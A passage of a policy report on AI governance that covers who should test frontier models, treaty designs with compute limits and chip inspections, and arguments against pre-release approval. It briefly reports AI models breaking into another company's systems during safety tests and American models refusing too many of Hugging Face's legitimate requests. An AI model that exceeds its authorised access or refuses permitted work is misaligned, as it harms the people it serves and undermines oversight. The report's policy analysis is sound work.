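These costs are small for the companies involved. Even if the gate cost $84 million a year, a fee of $4.2 million for each of the 20 models would pay for it. But even with enough money, the agency would need time to hire experienced testers, and if the law took effect before it had hired them, models would have to wait to be tested.

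### Who should do the testing?

A government agency can use classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that private testers lack, and it doesn't depend on developers for income. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. But the agency would have to compete with those companies for staff, and a president could use it against a company he disliked. Taxpayers would fund it unless the law required fees.

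Licensed private assessors can pay higher salaries and specialise. But under the July FRONTIER text, the developer hires its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The regulator can revoke the licence of an assessor that approves unsafe models, but injured people can sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random and paying the evaluators from a common fund, which would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

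This option would also take time, and compulsory assessment might not begin until about 18 months after the FRONTIER Act became law. The bill gives the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies then have a year after the first suitable assessor gets a licence. The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

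An industry body such as the one Hassabis proposes could draw on engineers who understand the newest models, at little cost to taxpayers. It would be the least independent of the three, because the companies paying for it could favour tests that their own products pass easily and newcomers find expensive. Independent experts on the board and federal supervision would help, but the supervisor would need enough expertise of its own to notice a weak test.

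The best arrangement is probably for a federal agency to run the classified tests and make the final decision, with licensed assessors doing much of the remaining work and developers paying into a common fund. An industry body could help write the tests without deciding which models pass.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

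The claim looks difficult to prove if it rests only on public statements. American antitrust law requires an agreement, and competitors who express similar opinions have not necessarily made one. The risk would be greater if they met privately and agreed that none of them would release a new model before a set date.

Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development if its tests found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). That coordination could expose it to antitrust claims. Stock exchanges faced similar claims for fixing the commissions their members charged, but in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision of those commissions protected them. An AI body might win similar protection if Congress gave a federal agency close control over it. A joint decision to delay models would be most exposed to a lawsuit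 during the voluntary phase, when the body would have no such law to protect it.

A gate run by a government agency avoids most of this risk. The agency would decide on each model separately, and a company that held back its model would be obeying the law, so it would not need an agreement with its rivals.

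## Proposals for a gate set by treaty

A strict national gate doesn't stop companies from releasing dangerous models in other countries. A treaty could commit many countries to the same gate. Existing conventions don't do this, and the UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework left the main terms open. Researchers have proposed three designs. One would certify national regulators, another would start with a broad convention and add detailed rules later, and the third would limit how AI companies train models.

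### Why a country might want its rivals bound too

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that domestic rules are not enough, partly because someone could use a model to design a biological agent in one country and release it in another, and partly because competition between countries can become a race to weaken regulation.

Suppose two rival countries are each considering a compulsory test before release. A country that adopts it alone delays its own models and still faces the other's untested ones. If both adopt it, neither falls behind the other and both are safer. A government might therefore refuse to require the test alone but still want a treaty, as long as it can check that its rival complies.

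How far a country falls behind by acting alone depends on the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than people. A 30-day test before release would set a country back much less than a pause. Competition is therefore a stronger reason for a treaty on long pauses than for one on release gates, but cross-border harm is a reason for both.

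### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would judge countries' regulation of civilian AI. It would work like this:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for AI regulation.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
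4. Members refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

The standards could require national licences for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. A developer would describe its training method, data and hardware to its national regulator before building the model. The developer or an outside body would evaluate the risks. The regulator would control access to the finished model and could prevent its release by withholding the licence. Large data centres would also need licences and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

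Countries often hesitate to punish a treaty partner because doing so hurts them too and each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But if one large market left, others might follow.

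The import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a car can't see whether an uncertified model wrote its software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect some restrictions would have to pass a necessity test under world trade law.

A bigger problem is that the proposal presumes leading AI states already regulate frontier models, but federal law in the United States, the most important of them, still requires no tests before release. The United States would probably fail certification today, and members would then have to give up American AI or ignore their own rule. Trager, Kreps and Harack's shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme. Without the United States, those players would have much less to offer or withhold.

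### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The best-known success is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It contained few concrete duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited specific chemicals.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid convention with a wide scope, and with specific duties and means of enforcement on issues where governments already agree. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might be a good candidate for such a duty, since the EU, American developers and Chinese experts all treat that risk as serious.

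The most detailed plan for a safety protocol comes from Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. It could divide AI into four levels:

| Level of risk | Rule under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
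| Extreme | No development until there are sufficient safety measures |

The second level could include a release gate. The top two levels restrict development, so officials would have to assign a model to a level before anyone had built and tested it. They would probably have to rely on training compute or on the results of earlier models.

The plan includes a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor countries, and a way to settle disputes. A core group could adopt the protocol first, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the UN's new talks on AI produce a similar structure, a single framework with annexes.

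This is the easiest of the three designs to sign, because governments can agree on broad aims while still disagreeing about tests. But the gate would be in the protocol, so a convention without a protocol might change very little.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It has precursors, including *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its limits depend on compute:

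| Amount of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like the one in the earlier worked example, would use 500 times the maximum. People could continue to use existing models.

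For a run that needs approval, the developer would report all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if it saw worrying abilities. This form of testing takes place before the model is finished, and models above the limit cannot gain approval by passing a test.

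Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on abilities, but they chose limits based on compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. They also want to stop development before a dangerous model exists, since governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as its training.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. The compute limits would not last unless research slowed too. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the agreement to accept, because it would bar scientists from studying certain topics.

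The United States and China would form the council in charge, and other countries could join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, so they propose stages. Governments would start by being open about their AI projects and taking other steps to build confidence, then add stronger controls until the full limits apply. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of making AI safe.

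The three designs therefore control different things:

| Design | Test before release | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Yes, through national licences | Licence needed above a compute threshold |
| Framework convention | Only if a protocol requires it | The proposed protocol would ban the most dangerous development |
| Superintelligence agreement | No general test | Approval above 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24 |

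### How inspectors could check compliance

In one respect, a release gate is easier to verify than a limit on training, because a public launch is hard to hide. Other countries would mainly need to know whether the tests were done honestly. A company can train a model in secret, so a training limit requires inspectors to know where the chips are and how they are being used.

The superintelligence agreement first requires each country to register, within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Countries must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They must also bring the chips into facilities that inspectors can visit, though the chips may remain privately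 owned.

Inspectors then look for chips missing from the register. They can compare the register with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians and encourage whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's growing chip industry makes tracking less certain.

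Finally, inspectors check how people use the registered chips. This is difficult because the same chip can run an existing model, which the agreement allows, or train a new one. Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, since large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly. They could also slow the connections between chips to make such training impractical. The operator could declare what it ran, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check whether the results match.

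Scher and colleagues calculate that a country hiding 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP with them. The table extends their calculation to larger groups of chips, assuming these work just as efficiently, and adds their estimates of how easily inspectors could find each group.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Chance of detection | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
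|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No registration needed | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Likely | About a day | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Very high | About 3 hours | 2 months |

A secret project could thus exceed the agreement's limit in less than two weeks with a cluster that inspectors might miss. The same cluster couldn't train a model as large as the earlier example in any useful time. Verification would work much better for a treaty that covered only the largest training runs, at least until better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

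Inspectors could monitor data centres with cameras and seals, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses to inspect nuclear facilities. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Controls built into the chips are much less advanced. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and late in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. They also say that technology for remotely proving what a chip is running is at an early stage. Their proposal therefore relies on inspectors in the building at first, and would require operators to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify.

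Checks on research would depend mostly on information from people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures may reveal a large project, but they could miss an idea that only one person knows.

Certification would need fewer chip inspections but would depend more on trust in each national regulator. A government could pass the right laws and then approve everything submitted by a company it favours. It could also move a project into a military programme. Schwab and colleagues found that exemptions for defence and national security are common, and that governments often regulate AI in these areas through unpublished documents. If a government publishes no rules for these areas, outsiders can't tell whether secret ones exist.

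### Is AI more like nuclear technology or aviation?

The nuclear comparison is useful for tracking chips. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and large data centres are similarly hard to conceal. When inspectors learned of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the agency began to also consider evidence from national intelligence services, as an AI inspectorate would need to do.

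But under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, these inspections verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. The countries with nuclear weapons share an interest in keeping them from others, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrict the countries that lead in AI. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. Trager and colleagues think this process is too political and too slow for AI.

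Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer comparison, because the two rivals inspected each other. The START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But missiles are larger and less numerous than chips, and no private company needed them to serve customers. The 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, offers a more practical lesson. An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest data centres.

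The certification proposal borrows more from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, and national authorities license pilots and aircraft. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards and can bar their airlines if they don't. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of monitoring as less intrusive than nuclear-style inspections of data centres.

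Trager and colleagues note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is encouraging, but better aircraft and training presumably account for much of it. They also report that 76% of countries complied with international standards on money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that compliance doesn't prove that criminals launder less money.

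The aviation model seems good for agreeing on tests and checking regulators, but less so for excluding a country that refuses to join. A country can stop an unsafe airline from landing at its airports, but people can reach a foreign AI model over the internet or download its weights. Countries also have a common interest in safe flights, whereas each may want its rival to have weaker AI.

### Objections and replies

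Distrust between the great powers is the most serious obstacle. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They would let each country use its own intelligence services and give both a veto, so neither would have to trust the other or an international body. But on a plain reading of Article III, a country that violated the treaty might be able to veto an inspection of its own site, because the council must approve surprise inspections and its proactive decisions need consensus.

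Companies and governments would also fear losing secrets. An inspector who reads a company's training code might learn the methods that give the company its advantage. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators, so that foreign officials never see the company's secrets. The superintelligence agreement would let international staff review code and data on site, but they couldn't take copies away and the system would log their access. The certification approach of Trager and colleagues protects secrets better, but it gives other countries less evidence that the tests were honest.

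Even setting standards can reveal technical information. If one country finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, it may need to ask for lower thresholds without explaining why. Trager and colleagues think the international organisation could sometimes accept such a recommendation without the technical reasons, but they expect frontier states to withhold some information that would help public safety.

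Another objection is that treaties are slow. The Council of Europe's convention took about two years to negotiate and contains mostly general duties. The talks included close allies, and according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the European Commission and the United States dominated them. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to reach. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

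Defenders have some good replies. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that established ICAO. The certification scheme might not need a treaty, because countries could create the organisation and then write its standards into their own trade laws. Under the superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could change a compute limit immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to 30 days without the council's approval. Once a treaty existed, these arrangements would help it keep up with AI, but they don't make the first agreement any easier. More than three years after Trager and colleagues published their proposal, governments have not set up the organisation.

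Poorer countries might see a treaty as a way for rich ones to keep AI for themselves. Under the superintelligence agreement, exporters would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it, and two governments would initially control the council. Certification could also shut out a country that can't afford a regulator.

Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation give countries without frontier developers seats on its board, and monitor companies for countries that ask for help. ICAO provides similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train staff there and resolve a significant safety concern. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further and propose separate protocols on access to AI and sharing its benefits. Richer countries would have to pay for this, and a promise of future benefits may not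 persuade a government that is losing access to chips now.

### What people in seven countries prefer

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether the public would favour international rules. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. An online survey company recruited the participants to match each country's population by age, gender and education.

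Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. This design shows how much each feature changes people's choices.

Across all seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The results for China, the two European countries and the United States were:

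| Country | Average agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No statistically clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

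Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies are out of step with what citizens want. That fits the American results on safety, but the survey offers less support for a treaty. In China and the United States, the two countries a treaty needs most, the public did not prefer international rules. Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, which the certification proposal does not cover.

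The survey had no questions about release tests or limits on training. Germany was the only EU member surveyed, so the results can't represent Europe as a whole. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

The survey also can't show what people would give up for these proposals, because it presented them without drawbacks such as delaying a useful product or giving a rival country an advantage. An American who likes international rules in general might still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. The survey doesn't show whether people would vote on the issue, or how far the Chinese government would follow public opinion if it changed.

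## The case against requiring approval before release

Many people who think AI could do serious harm still oppose requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Some would rather regulate how people use AI and strengthen society's defences. Others fear that requiring approval would delay useful models, protect the biggest companies from competition or give officials a power they would abuse.

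### Regulating uses and building defences

A model's answer is usually only one step towards harm. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a hacking tool works only on systems that still have the flaw it exploits. Advocates of use-based regulation would focus regulation on what people do with a model. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), they argue that this protects innovation because developers can experiment without a licence.

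Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold a related view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and that alignment (getting models to do what people intend) is one useful defence among several.

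They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to transforming society, because people and organisations take time to change. They criticise both those who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe and those who treat preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central.

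In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on predicted harm, restricts companies that did not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by Congress would do the first two but not the third. They also expect licensing to expand, because a government trying to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers would have to restrict open weights and even customers' access to capable closed models, and might end up controlling research.

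Opponents of required approval propose a long list of ordinary measures instead. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. They could also screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. The tools were freely available, and defenders came to use them routinely.

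The best reply is that many of these defences don't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk, and that the American government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) add that AI is spreading through the country's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the resulting risks.

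A delay before release could give defenders time to catch up. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer". Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, and think voluntary tests before release could help defenders prepare if done well. A short delay therefore works well alongside a programme to build resilience, but achieves little if nobody uses the extra time to fix anything.

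Rules about uses also don't easily cover harm that no user intended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. No customer had misused any of these models, but approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins. These cases better support Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or uses.

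### What delay costs

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is the best-known critic of requiring approval. In June 2026 he warned that "an FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. He put the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks, he argued that "permissionless innovation" had helped America win the internet and could help it win in AI too (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). He favors targeted measures to deal with the risks.

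Delay can also leave people less safe. A hospital could use a model that finds software flaws to repair its systems, but those flaws stay open while it waits for the model's release. Caution has already hurt defenders in one case. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models because American models refused too many of its requests, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The refusals came from the models' safeguards, not an approval process, but a cautious regulator might well demand stricter safeguards.

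Nobody seems to have measured what people lose when a frontier model's release is delayed. The closest evidence comes from medicines. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to speed up its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Slow approval can therefore kill people, but Congress dealt with this by funding faster reviews and kept the approval requirement.

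For AI, much depends on whether the delay accumulates. If every model waits 30 days while its developer continues research, each reaches the public 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. On Sacks's own estimate, the American lead in released models would shrink once, from 6–9 months to 5–8 months. The loss would be larger if the wait deprived developers of revenue or user feedback they needed for the next model. It would be larger still for a model that failed its review and had to wait months for another.

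Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 in the White House's draft order a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying new models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). He was talking about a voluntary review, but a compulsory one of the same length could also run while the company prepares its launch, and the rules could give defenders access to the model before the public gets it.

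The five senators are more worried that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers away from American models. As evidence, they note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June export ban. The rise is a sign of what investors expected, but it doesn't show that customers switched. The senators propose a clear law rather than an end to government review.

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares this with new EU rules that will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December, so an injured person won't have to prove that the company was careless. Liability works well for ordinary defects, because a company that expects to pay for harm has reason to prevent it. It works less well for an epidemic, which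 could cost more than any developer is worth and might be impossible to trace to one model. The EU also applies liability alongside the AI Act's safety rules for frontier models, rather than in place of them.

### An advantage for large companies and closed models

Approval costs would fall harder on small companies, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and security staff over many customers. The $4.2 million review fee in the earlier example of developer-funded approval would take less than 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 42% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Carpenter and Ezell found that most of the cost of approval lies in testing, which adds to the disadvantage because a small developer may have to pay for nearly as many tests as a large one.

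Requiring approval can favor older and larger companies even when officials treat everyone fairly and do not set out to protect them. Carpenter made this argument about drug approval in *Protection without Capture*, a 2004 paper based on a mathematical model. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because an agency that had already tested five of OpenAI's models would know the company's systems and staff, and would need longer to understand a newcomer's.

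The White House framework has given critics an example, because officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). More than two dozen organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework in a September letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They warn that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

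The exemption for open-weight models could help their developers by sparing them a review. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Developers of open models don't know whether they could voluntarily submit one for review.

This episode is better evidence against secret rules than against requiring approval. The framework is voluntary, and officials could publish everything except the test questions so that every developer could prepare for it, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out.

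The cost to developers can also be partly reduced. Sacks objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundred times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That would be a fair criticism of a rule based on compute alone, but Anthropic's June framework would spare most small companies because it covers only developers that also have large AI revenue or research spending. If public funding covered the short screening test suggested earlier, only the developers of dangerous models would have to pay for a full review.

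Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. A sensible approval requirement would be stricter for them than for closed models, which would put their developers at a disadvantage even if every official were fair. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that users in countries without adequate computing infrastructure would also lose. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad. Gomes expects restrictions to increase dependence on foreign services and to push some use into places where nobody can monitor it.

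Most of the models he has in mind are small enough to run on ordinary servers, and an approval requirement limited to the most dangerous models would exempt nearly all of them. But small models are improving, and some may eventually become dangerous enough to need approval. Supporters of the requirement would then have to tell a university in a poorer country that it can't have a useful model because someone elsewhere might misuse it. That would be justified in the worst cases, but the university would still be worse off without the model.

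### Punishing companies and controlling what models say

An official who can block a company's main product can ask the company for favours, and hinting at a delay may be enough to get them. The James Madison Institute argues that vetting before release would give the White House immense leverage over developers, and cites China's political review of chatbots as a warning.

American officials have already treated similar models differently. By May 2026 the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, for reasons of national security. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the White House did not examine OpenAI's wider distribution of GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that model almost as capable. GPT-5.5 was slightly weaker, which may have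 justified the difference. But the government had published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell a security judgement from favouritism.

A government could also attach political conditions to approval, as the United States has already done with its own purchases. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A government has some freedom to choose what it buys, but if it made the same demand a condition of release, it would control what everyone else can use.

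The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to require approval before release. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it lacked three safeguards: the censor had to either license a film quickly or go to court to stop it, the censor had to prove that the law did not protect the film, and the court had to give a prompt final ruling. In 2002 the Court held that permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech do not need all of these safeguards, though they still need clear standards and access to a court.

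US courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unlawful prior restraint on publishing source code. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. The comparison with source code is imperfect, because people don't read billions of model weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with code. But a model's answers look much more like speech, and users may have a right to receive them.

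An approval requirement based on whether a model can break into a network therefore has a much better chance in court than one based on the model's opinions. It would be most vulnerable when applied to open-weight models, where its supporters want it to be strictest, because publishing weights is closer to ordinary publication than running a paid service is. Under the deadline rule suggested earlier, open-weight developers would have to keep waiting if a decision was late, and a court that treated the weights as speech might well reject that rule.

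Other parts of American law protect companies. The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away property, and courts can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. In the EU, the Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge those decisions in the EU's courts.

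Published criteria, deadlines, reasons and judicial review would each stop a different abuse:

| What an official might do | Main safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demand changes to a model's political answers | A published test limited to named dangers | Pressure outside the formal review |
| Hold up a company the president dislikes | The same deadline for everyone | Repeated requests for information that stop the clock |
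| Pass one model and fail a similar one | Published reasons for each decision | Differences hidden in classified evidence |
| Invent a security reason | Quick review by a judge | Judges' reluctance to question security claims |

These safeguards would work fairly well against formal decisions but less well against private pressure, because a company that needs approval for its next model may not want to sue over the current one. The five senators asked the administration which legal powers it relies on when it asks a company to change a model, even informally, and how it records those requests. A law could require officials to put every such request in writing and send it to Congress, which would make threats riskier for officials.

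Officials could still abuse their power without an approval requirement. The government forced Fable 5 offline in June using only its export powers. An approval requirement with clear limits could reduce officials' discretion if it replaced those powers, but the critics would be right to expect more abuse if it were added to them.

### Would a better gate satisfy the critics?

Some critics would drop most of their objections if the rules were better designed. The organisations that wrote to Trump want him to publish the framework, though they accept that parts of it may have to stay secret. The five senators ask for a public process set by law, with notice, evidence and a way to appeal. Complaints about low compute thresholds and open-ended reviews are also about design.

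Sacks would probably still object. He fears that voluntary vetting works like licensing and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to a Politico report that Kahn cites. But he has called standards for transparency and auditing a good idea if the auditors are truly independent of AI companies (ifeng's *White House Technology Adviser Attacks US AI Giants* (2026)). Kapoor and Narayanan describe transparency and auditing as common ground between people who disagree about AI's dangers. An auditor's report doesn't by itself stop a release, so all of them can support auditing without accepting a requirement for approval before release.

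Three objections apply to any approval requirement, however well Congress designs it. It will sometimes hold back a model that would have done more good than harm, it will burden open-weight models the most, and it will give some official the power to block a release. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, and hard to justify for the rest.

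Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest avoiding overregulation for now while building up the government's ability to act later. *Certified Safe* favours approval but also lists work that governments should pursue seriously before requiring it for frontier models. Both approaches leave a period in which the government can test models but does not require approval before release. If a very dangerous model appeared during that time, officials would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or improvise with other laws, as they did in June.

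## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

A release gate depends on what its tests can prove. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that a model can't or won't do it.

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on what it can do, whether its safeguards hold and whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model that can break into a bank's network might still be acceptable as a customer service chatbot, if filters stop customers from using that ability and the model doesn't use it unprompted. Each point needs its own test. Testers measure ability with the safeguards off and attack the safeguards separately. To study behaviour, they give the model a task and watch for actions nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed the abilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to dig.watch's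 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Why a test of ability gives a lower bound

A model that fails a task in testing might still complete it for someone who uses different tools, a larger budget or different instructions. A test of ability therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. How close that bound is to the model's true ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance.

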